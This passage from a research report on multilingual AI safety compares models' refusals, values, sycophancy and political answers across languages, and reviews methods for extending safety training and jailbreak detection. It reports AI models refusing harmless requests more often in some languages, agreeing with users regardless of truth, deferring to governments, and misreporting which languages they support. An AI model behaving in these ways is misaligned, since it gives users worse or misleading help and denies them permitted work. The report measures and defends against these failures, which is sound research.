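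Opus 4.6 gave harmful replies most often in English, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 gave them least often in English. Anthropic calls the differences for Opus 4.6 minimal, and every rate is below 1%. But the differences are probably not just noise, because English and Arabic are 0.76 percentage points apart and the margin of error for a single language is roughly 0.13 points. That estimate is based on the 0.05-point margin for all seven languages together and assumes that each supplied a seventh of the replies.

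Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests about three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English. It also gave fewer harmful replies in those two languages, so it seems to have been more cautious in general, not necessarily better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But in Russian, it gave fewer harmful replies than in English without refusing more harmless requests.

These requests are easy for recent models, so testing with them can hide a large weakness. Anthropic made a harder set of 140,000 prompts by disguising the intent of harmful requests and adding elaborate justifications to harmless ones. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of the harmless prompts in this set, compared with 0.04% of the ordinary harmless prompts in English. Anthropic ran the harder set only in English, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.6's extra caution in Arabic and Hindi would grow with harder prompts.

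A request's topic can matter much more than its language. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview from spring 2026, that model's results differed little across the same seven languages. But it failed on more than 25% of harmful requests about illegal drugs and other controlled substances, compared with under 5% for Opus 4.6.

Two later Anthropic cards use the same seven languages but pool the results. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports safe replies to 96.34% of harmful requests, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports 94.67%. Both rates are without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service, the rates rise to 98.54% and 99.53%.

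A pooled rate can hide a weak result in one language. For example, a pooled rate of 94.67% across seven languages with equal numbers of prompts could mean 96% in six of them and about 86.7% in the seventh. But without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests, so its refusal rate for them was zero in every language tested.

None of the seven languages is low-resource, so these results do not contradict the much higher rates of unsafe replies that Migone found in 78 low-resource languages. Anthropic states in its cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 that output quality varies by language, but the refusal tests in those cards do not cover the languages where quality is likely to be worst.

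Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for factual honesty in 12 languages, including Hebrew and Indonesian. The questions came from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and Claude answered each in the language of its article. The main score was the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, so answering "I don't know" scored better than answering incorrectly. Opus 4.6 scored highest of the Claude models when it reasoned before answering. The test covers local knowledge that translated questions would miss. But each language has its own questions, so a lower score in Hindi than in German could mean only that the Hindi questions were harder.

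### Replies in a language the user did not use

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. This fault is the opposite of default-language bias. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had written in informal English about being awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

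Anthropic investigated with an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. The oracle's descriptions mentioned Russian starting at the word "next", which comes before "vodka" in the message. A few words later, the oracle described the text as broken English, probably translated from Russian. In a sparse autoencoder, a feature for Russia also became active at "next". In four other conversations, which ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the oracle again named the language well before the model began to reply.

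These switches therefore look different from the slips in which a wrong-language token is only slightly more probable than a right one. The model seems to have inferred the user's native language and then answered in it. But Anthropic picked the five conversations because the model had switched, so they do not show how often it infers a user's native language and still replies in English. Anthropic also does not report how often the switches happen or trace them to a stage of training. Oh and colleagues suspected that training models not to fall back on English teaches them to treat any sign of another language as a request for it, which would fit these cases.

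Nobody has published a good estimate of how often deployed assistants reply in the wrong language. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) estimates that ChatGPT does so over 40 million times a day. The paper applies GPT-4o's error rate on the Language Confusion Benchmark, where the model scored 96% to 98%, to two billion daily queries. This assumes that users' queries resemble the benchmark's prompts. It doesn't account for how many are English questions that call for English answers, which carry much less risk.

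### Political answers in the local language

Anthropic also found that earlier Claude models sometimes gave different answers in English and in the local language to political questions about countries that restrict political speech. The local-language answers contained no plain falsehoods, but they often stayed closer to the government's position and gave less of the information that contradicts it.

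Anthropic asked its models questions that are controversial in a particular country, once in English and once in a local language. Opus 4.5 graded each answer from 1 (opposed to the government's position) through 5 (balanced) to 10 (in full agreement). Staff compared answers by hand and found that the grades generally captured the trend. The published comparison covers four countries where the company had already seen language strongly affect the answers.

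Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 deferred to governments significantly more in the local language. The gap was much smaller in Opus 4.5, then grew slightly in Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the improvement to training meant to make answers to controversial questions more consistent across languages. If that is right, developers can reduce such differences even when they come from pretraining data.

For example, when asked in Chinese whether Tibet is part of China, Sonnet 4.5 said yes, called it one of China's five autonomous regions, and did not mention any dispute. Opus 4.5 described the positions of both the Chinese government and the Tibetan government-in-exile, including the latter's claim that China occupied Tibet by force in 1950. Opus 4.6 acknowledged that some Tibetans want independence or more autonomy, but did not mention the government-in-exile or its claim of occupation.

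A small gap shows that a model is consistent across languages, but its answers may still be unbalanced. A model that scored 8 in both languages would have no gap and would still favour the government. The countries chosen are also better suited to checking whether a known problem has improved than to estimating how common it is. The grader was itself a Claude model, so it may have missed omissions that other Claude models also make.

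### Values in 309,815 conversations

Political questions are a small part of what people ask. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, covers a much wider range of real conversations. The team worked as follows:

1. They took 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's replies, such as encouragement and accuracy, and grouped them by hand into 339.
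2. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task. These were spread evenly over three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most common on Claude's chat service, with about 5,000 for each pairing.
3. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in the replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.
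4. A statistical method then found which values tend to appear together and reduced them to four axes, each running between two contrasting groups of values.

The comparison controls for task, topic and the user's values, so a difference between languages should not arise merely because Hindi speakers, for example, ask about different things. The table shows where Claude leaned furthest towards each end.

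| Axis | First end | Second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference (accommodating the user) or caution (guarding against harm) | Arabic | English |
| Warmth (encouragement, positive framing) or rigour (accuracy, precision) | Hindi and Arabic | English and Russian |
| Depth (nuance, explanation) or brevity (doing only what the user asked) | English | Arabic |
| Candour (admitting uncertainty) or execution (a polished, confident result) | Dutch | Indonesian |

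Claude's behaviour differed most between languages in how it balanced warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite phrases and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

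These leanings are averages, and a reply can be both warm and rigorous. The four axes together account for only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. For scale, the study also compared models and found that, on the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24, a gap of 0.38. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. The study's sample is large enough to detect that gap easily, but it would be hard to notice in a single chat.

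Yoo and colleagues found that the internal representation of the assistant's character differs between languages, but they did not establish whether users would notice. Anthropic's study, which covered another model and did not use activations, found differences in the model's replies.

A weakness of the measurement is that Claude did the labelling in all 20 languages. If an Arabic reply opens with a conventional courtesy, Claude may count it as warmth even though an Arabic speaker would barely notice it. Users may also differ between languages in ways the controls miss, such as age or profession. A test with matched prompts would avoid this second problem but would be less realistic than actual conversations.

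Anthropic does not know what causes the differences, but suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. The kind of text may matter as well, since Claude might pick up different values from a language that appears in the training data mainly as professional writing. If the training aims for candour, the amount of data cannot fully explain the differences, because Claude leaned towards candour most in Dutch, which has far less text than English.

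### Agreeing with the user

Accommodating users is often helpful, but it can become sycophancy, which means agreeing with them whether or not they are right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured sycophancy in six open models and 38 languages. The models have 7 to 24 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial assistants.

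The team did not let the models write replies, because poor grammar in a weak language can be hard to tell from agreement. They wrote two fixed replies to each prompt, one that endorses the user's view and one that disagrees or refuses, and checked which the model found more likely. For a reply of $N$ tokens, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to token number $i$ once it has read the prompt and the earlier part of the reply. The score is

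$$S = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N},$$

the average log-probability per token. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scores higher. There were 150 prompts on each of 33 topics in every language, and two fluent annotators per language checked the translations.

Shah and colleagues sort the languages into 19 high-resource ones, 14 low-resource ones and five that are almost absent from instruction tuning, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. They count Hindi as low-resource, though many other studies place it higher. The rates are in per cent.

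| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

The rate rises in every model from the first column to the last. Dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, got no extra protection. In Qwen, the gap between the first and last groups was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on dangerous ones.

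The models may mainly be losing their preference for disagreement, which is a simpler explanation for the rise than the growing preference for agreement described in the paper. A model that could not tell the two replies apart would pick the agreeing one about half the time, and most of the rates in the last column are within eight points of 50%. That would still be a failure of alignment to carry over, but not a sign of sycophancy. This explanation does not account for the worst cases, in which several models preferred agreement on dangerous topics more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

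Shah and colleagues link the failures to the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. In Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy tended to be higher in languages whose words the tokeniser breaks into more pieces. This is a correlation, although they describe some of the evidence as causal. The tokeniser also affects the score directly, because the score averages log-probability per token. For example, an agreeing reply with a total log-probability of −20 over 10 tokens averages −2.0, while a refusal with −24 over 15 tokens averages −1.6, so the refusal scores higher. If the tokeniser had split the agreeing reply into 20 tokens with the same total, it would average −1.0 and score higher than the refusal, although neither reply's probability had changed.

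Gemma and Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, did about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The paper attributes this to their training data rather than their size, but they are also the two largest of the six models, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations. Their much higher rates in the last group suggest, however, that size alone is not enough.

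### Which languages models say they support

A Khmer speaker might ask an assistant whether it supports Khmer before relying on it. Mukherjee and colleagues tested how far users can trust such answers from five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B. They used 20 different English wordings to ask each model to list the languages it supports. Then they had it write a sentence in every language it had named and ran a language identifier on the sentences.

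GPT-5.4 and Claude each named 187 languages over the 20 wordings, but Gemini named only 18. The lists changed greatly with the wording, and Llama's ranged from one language to 183. After the check, 134 of Llama's languages remained, but English was the only one it had named and written correctly every time.

The lists were also a poor guide to what the models could do. The team tested the models on stories, conversations with a language learner, translation and programming in up to 203 languages, and on longer writing in 141. In the longer writing, all five models stayed in the requested language when plenty of text was available in it, and they differed most in the languages with the least text. Gemini did best in this hardest group, although its list of languages was the shortest.

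A model can reply in Quechua and still answer poorly. The researchers had told the models they could decline requests. On the four shorter kinds of task, the models still usually attempted more than 94% of the requests, and often more than 98%, but got far fewer of them right. A user therefore usually gets an answer, with no warning that it may be bad.

Mukherjee and colleagues want developers to publish a list of supported languages for each version of a model, with quality and safety results for each language, and to have the model decline requests when its support for the language is inadequate. They say that no major provider officially lists its languages, although Meta named eight for Llama 3. Publishing results by language seems clearly right, and Anthropic's February card shows that it is feasible. The proposal to decline requests is harder to judge. The researchers note that a model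 strong in Spanish and Portuguese might understand a request in Mirandese, a small language of Portugal, without being able to write it well. If the model declined the whole request, the speaker would not get help that the model could give in Portuguese.

### When a difference is a failure

Anthropic is unsure how much of the variation in Claude's values between languages is desirable. The document describing the values it wants Claude to express does not specify how they should vary by language. Claude might be following each language's conversational norms, or training might have produced the intended behaviour more fully in some languages than in others.

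There is a good argument for letting an assistant's manner vary by language, since a reply that sounds efficient in English can sound rude in another language. Holding every language to the English profile would impose English manners on all of them. Mukherjee and colleagues object that models often carry the norms of English speakers into other languages, and they consider culture-specific behaviour essential in real use. By that reasoning, extra warmth in Hindi may show that the model has learned Hindi properly.

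But nobody designed the current differences. Anthropic writes that Claude's values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose". The Hindi text that happened to be in the training data is weak evidence of how Hindi speakers want an assistant to treat them. Language is also a poor guide to a person's circumstances. Someone who describes a crisis in Hindi may need a helpline in London, and someone who asks about Tibet in Chinese may live in Singapore. Although Mukherjee and colleagues are concerned with culture, they also want reliability and safety to be comparable across languages.

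A difference between languages can reasonably be called a failure if a bilingual person who asked the same question in both would come away with different beliefs about the facts, the risks or the quality of their own work. Differences in courtesy would be acceptable. Sonnet 4.5's answer about Tibet is a failure if the English answer mentions the dispute. Refusing a harmless question in Arabic but not in English is also a failure, but a small one because it happens with about 1% of such questions.

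The business plan is harder to judge. If the Hindi reply lists the same faults as the Russian one in kinder words, it is a fitting adaptation, but if it leaves some out, the Hindi speaker has received worse advice. Anthropic's axes cannot distinguish these cases because they measure the values a reply expresses, not its conclusions. Giving Claude the same plan in both languages and counting the faults it names would be a more direct test. Anthropic proposes asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, which could show whether the warmer replies serve them well.

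## Trials of methods that extend safety training to more languages

Collecting expert safety data in every language users write would be expensive, so researchers have tried cheaper ways to get models to refuse harmful requests in languages other than English. Some methods translate English safety data or use the model's English refusals as a guide, while others edit a small part of the model or add a separate filter. Several of these methods sharply reduced harmful replies to MultiJail's translated prompts. There is much less evidence on whether they also cause over-refusal or help in languages left out of the training.

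### Translated safety examples

The simplest method is to translate harmful English requests and their refusals, then train on the translations. Deng and colleagues proposed an early version, Self-Defence, in which the model itself translates the English examples. They included ordinary questions with helpful answers so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared several such methods. They used 50 harmful English requests to make 500 training examples in ten languages, then tuned two models on them. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B as percentages. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge that the model answered correctly.

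| Training data | Harmful replies, all languages | Harmful replies, low-resource | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 47.0 |
| Translated requests and refusals | 1.1 | 2.0 | 56.0 | 25.2 |
| Same, plus general examples | 2.7 | 6.9 | 53.0 | 10.1 |
| Self-Defence | 7.9 | 16.4 | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| English requests, refusals in ten languages | 0.2 | 0.1 | 61.0 | 44.2 |

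Training on translated refusals nearly eliminated harmful replies, but accuracy outside English fell to 25.2%, about the score from random guessing on four-option questions. Adding general examples, which should have protected the model's abilities, lowered accuracy further, to 10.1%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, perhaps because it was refusing.

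The other model, DeepSeek LLM 7B, lost much less accuracy. Training on translated refusals cut its harmful replies from 22.4% to 2.2%, while its accuracy outside English fell only from 31.6% to 30.0%. Training on translations therefore does not always do as much damage as it did to Llama.

Translation quality also matters. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 carefully filtered translated examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also cite evidence that tuning an aligned model on a new language can weaken its safety even when the new data are harmless. Developers who add a language should therefore retest refusals in the languages the model already handled.

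### English requests with refusals in other languages

The last row of the table is the method Zhang, Guo and colleagues propose. They leave each harmful request in English, put an instruction such as "Please answer in Swahili" in front of it, and train the model to give a fixed refusal in Swahili. The English wording is meant to trigger the refusal behavior the model has already learned. In Llama, English refusal words such as "Sorry" were among the 40 most likely next tokens about four times as often with these prompts as with prompts translated into low-resource languages such as Swahili and Javanese.

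An earlier test suggested that the language of the reply matters more than the language of the request. When both were in a low-resource language, Llama gave harmful replies 18.8% of the time. The rate was 13.0% when an English request asked for a reply in the low-resource language, but only 2.9% when a request in that language asked for a reply in English. This fits the evidence that models often recognise harm in languages where they fail to refuse. However, the researchers counted only prompts for which the model used the requested language in all three versions, so they would have excluded a prompt if the model refused in English when asked to answer in Javanese.

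After training, Llama gave harmful replies to about 7 of MultiJail's 3,150 prompts. The harmful requests in the training data were all in English, so the model must have carried its refusals over to translated requests. But the training data included refusals in all ten test languages, so the trial does not show how the model would respond in other languages.

The trial also did not check whether the model learned to refuse any English request that begins by naming a reply language, even a harmless one such as a request for a recipe in Swahili. It may have, because every training example began that way and ended in a refusal. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge would not reveal this.

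### Matching the English reward gap

Preference tuning on English data transfers unevenly, and translated preference data can be noisy. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, instead use the model's own preference for safe answers in English as the target for other languages. For a harmful request $x$ with a safe answer $y_s$ and an unsafe answer $y_u$, they define the reward gap as

$$g = \frac{\log \pi(y_s \mid x)}{|y_s|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_u \mid x)}{|y_u|},$$

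where $\pi$ is again the model's probability for an answer and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals.

Llama 3.1 8B had an average gap of 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. A token in the safe answer was therefore about 4.9 times as probable as one in the unsafe answer in English ($e^{1.58}$), but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. Training minimises

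$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[(\beta g_\ell - g_{en})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_{en} - h_{en}^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2\right].$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the gap in the other language, $g_{en}$ is the original model's gap for the same example in English, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. With $\beta = 1$, a Swahili gap of 0.05 gives a first term of about 2.34, and raising the gap to 1.2 reduces the term to 0.14. Unlike the DPO loss, this term also penalises a gap that grows too large. The second term keeps the model's English activations, $h_{en}$, close to their original values.

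The team translated 100 English examples into six languages with Google Translate, which gave 700 training pairs including the English ones. The table shows the percentage of MultiJail prompts on which each model failed to give a meaningful refusal. The averages cover English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili.

| Model | Average, before | Average, DPO | Average, MPO | Swahili, before | Swahili, MPO |
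|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 37.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.0 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 14.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6 | 36.0 | 30.3 | 98.1 | 92.4 |

(The paper gives Llama's average after MPO as 5.98%, but its six results average 5.50%.)

Qwen's failure rate in Swahili is extreme because irrelevant replies count as failures here. The model scored only 2.4 out of 10 for answering ordinary Swahili requests and often wrote something unrelated to the prompt. Safety training can do little about such weak Swahili, which supports the argument that pretraining limits how far alignment can spread.

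MPO hardly affected general ability. Llama's average score for answering ordinary requests rose from 5.17 to 5.25 out of 10, and its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 48.5% to 47.9%. Neither test measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues' results for Llama show little advantage from using the English gap instead of a fixed target, although they credit the gap with giving better guidance for each example. When they replaced the gap with a constant 1.58 for every example, the failure rate was 5.1%, slightly lower than MPO's, and the score for ordinary requests was 5.17, compared with MPO's 5.25.

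The size of the target seems to matter more than its source. A constant target of 0.5 gave a failure rate of 21.2%, and the Arabic gap, which averages 0.60, gave 17.0%. A constant of 0.1 and the Bengali gap of about 0.04 both left the model worse than before training. But size does not explain everything, because training towards Qwen's Chinese gap worked better than training towards its English gap, even though the two were almost equal.

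### Soteria

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, change only about 3% of a model's parameters, which they choose separately for each language. The parameters belong to attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers translate simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, into the language. They give the model worked examples with the answers shuffled, so that it tends to fail.
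2. They restore one head's normal activation at a time and measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes. The heads with the largest effect are the ones they edit.
3. They train a copy of the model on harmful questions and answers, then subtract the original weights from the copy's. The result is the "harm vector".
4. They keep only the part of the harm vector that belongs to the output weights of the chosen heads, and subtract a multiple of it from the original model.

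The edited weights are $M - \lambda H$, where $M$ stands for the original weights, $H$ for the reduced harm vector and $\lambda$ for the strength of the edit. The method needs the translated tasks but no refusals in the target language.

Banerjee and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in 12 languages, including Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. They report large drops in harmful replies across high-, medium- and low-resource languages, with no loss of overall performance. MultiJail covers only five of the 12 languages, so they used Google Translate for the other seven.

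They also built a test, XThreatBench, with 250 prompts per language. They kept only prompts that an automatic tool scored as highly toxic, so it is a weak test of how models handle dangerous requests in polite wording. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers dropped any that its content filter blocked, which may have included the most harmful ones.

*Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a safety prompt on requests in several languages, without changing the model's weights. The prompt gave some protection even in languages not used in training.

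### Distillation that made safety worse

A developer might also train a model to copy a stronger model's refusals, which is known as distillation. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports a trial with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. The researchers collected its responses to about 28,000 prompts from XSafety and trained three "student" models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, to imitate them using only the text of the responses.

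According to Lemofouet and colleagues, unfiltered distillation raised the success rate of harmful MultiJail prompts by up to 16.6 percentage points. They suggest that ambiguous "boundary" refusals among the teacher's replies interfered with the student models' training. Removing those replies reduced the loss of safety.

The explanation is plausible because the student is trained only on the teacher's text, which does not show why the teacher partly declined. XSafety may have made this worse, since not all of its items are harmful requests. By contrast, the English-proxy method trains on one fixed refusal per language, and MPO uses refusals that the model generated in English. Clear refusals may matter more than a stronger teacher, though no trial has compared these methods on the same data.

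### Separate filters

Another option is to leave the assistant unchanged and have a second model screen its prompts or replies. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MLJailDe, a small detector for jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past an assistant's safeguards. The detector covers English and ten other languages, including Burmese, Javanese and Swahili.

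The researchers started with 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks. A language model translated each prompt into every language three times and then back into English. The researchers kept a translation only if it preserved the prompt's meaning and, for a jailbreak, if it still worked. During training, a second objective pulled jailbreaks in different languages together in the detector's internal representations and pushed harmless prompts away from them.

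In the best of five runs on 660 test prompts, the detector caught 97.3% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about one of the 330 harmless prompts, for an F1 score of 98.5%. Its average F1 score across the five runs was 97.3%. GPT-5, asked only whether each prompt was safe, had an F1 score of 95.5%. It missed almost no jailbreaks but wrongly flagged about 30 harmless prompts.

The detector trained on English alone caught only 10.6% of the jailbreaks, or about 35 of 330. If those included all 30 in English, it caught only about five of the 300 in other languages. Training on translations without quality checks raised the F1 score to 96.7%. This is within the normal variation between runs of the full method, so the trial does not show that filtering the translations helped.

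Jiang and colleagues also left out each language in turn. The average F1 score in the omitted language was 97.1%, with a low of 87.7% in Burmese. This is good evidence of transfer, but each language had only 60 test prompts, all translated from English.

Larger guard models aim to cover many kinds of harm. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers 119, and both rely heavily on machine-translated English safety data. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested both models on hate speech in 11 languages, using cases that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. The hateful cases contain no slurs or explicit insults. The harmless cases resemble hate speech on the surface, for example because they quote a hateful remark to condemn it.

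| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 9.3 | 63.5 | 4.3 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

PolyGuard did worse in Arabic than in English on both measures, although Arabic is one of its training languages. Qwen3Guard could hardly distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones in Hindi, where its AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.84 in English. Measuring only false alarms would have hidden this weakness, because Qwen3Guard flagged the fewest harmless cases in Hindi.

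A larger model did not solve the problem in Arabic or Hindi. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic. The AUC in Hindi stayed at 0.54.

PolyGuard's rates of missed hate in its best and worst languages were 39.3 points apart. Chance alone would be expected to produce a gap of 12.7 points if the guard worked equally well in every language. The overall error rates are harder to interpret because both guards are designed to judge requests to an assistant, and this test gave them statements like those people post online. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells harm detection, but they did not test its product.

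Filters made for one region may do better on local text. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a filter that its developers trained on Singapore's categories of harm and its mix of English and other languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services on 17 tests, and adding plainly translated training data made it worse. The comparison comes from the developers, so it is not independent.

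### Comparing the trials

The table compares the main methods. Figures for the first three rows are for Llama models.

| Method | Data needed | Tested on | Effect on safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated refusals | 50 English requests, translated with refusals | 10 languages | Harmful replies 10.9% → 1.1% | Accuracy outside English 47.0% → 25.2% |
| English as defence proxy | 50 English requests, one refusal per language | 10 languages | Harmful replies 10.9% → 0.2% | Accuracy outside English 47.0% → 44.2% |
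| MPO | 100 English preference pairs, translated | 6 languages on MultiJail | Failures to refuse 31.9% → 5.5% | Little change in ability |
| Soteria | Harmful examples, simple tasks in each language | 12 languages | Large drops in all resource groups | No overall loss reported |
| Distillation from o1-mini | About 28,000 prompts with the teacher's replies | MultiJail | Up to 16.6 points worse if unfiltered | Needs filtering of the teacher's replies |
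| MLJailDe | 540 English prompts, translated and checked | 11 languages | Catches about 97% of jailbreaks | An extra model to run |
| PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard 8B | Large multilingual datasets, much of them translated | 11 languages | Miss 1% to 77% of implicit hate | Flag 20% to 69% of harmless look-alikes |

The rows cannot be used to rank the methods. MPO's starting rate was three times that of the English-proxy method, partly because the MPO trial counted irrelevant replies as failures. The two trials also used different versions of Llama and different sets of languages.

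The MultiJail tests of translated refusals, the English proxy, MPO and distillation all used translated prompts, as did the tests of MLJailDe. Soteria's trial also used translated prompts, except in its own benchmark, XThreatBench. Translated prompts miss harms that have no English counterpart, and the guard models' results in Arabic are a reason not to assume that the methods work well against such harms.

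Over-refusal is the more urgent gap because it is easy to measure. The trials of steering with a calibrated classifier and of training only the safety pathways checked for it, but the trials of MPO and the English proxy tested general ability instead. A developer who wants to use MPO or the English proxy should first test it on harmless but sensitive questions, such as how to store medicines safely, in each language it is meant to cover.
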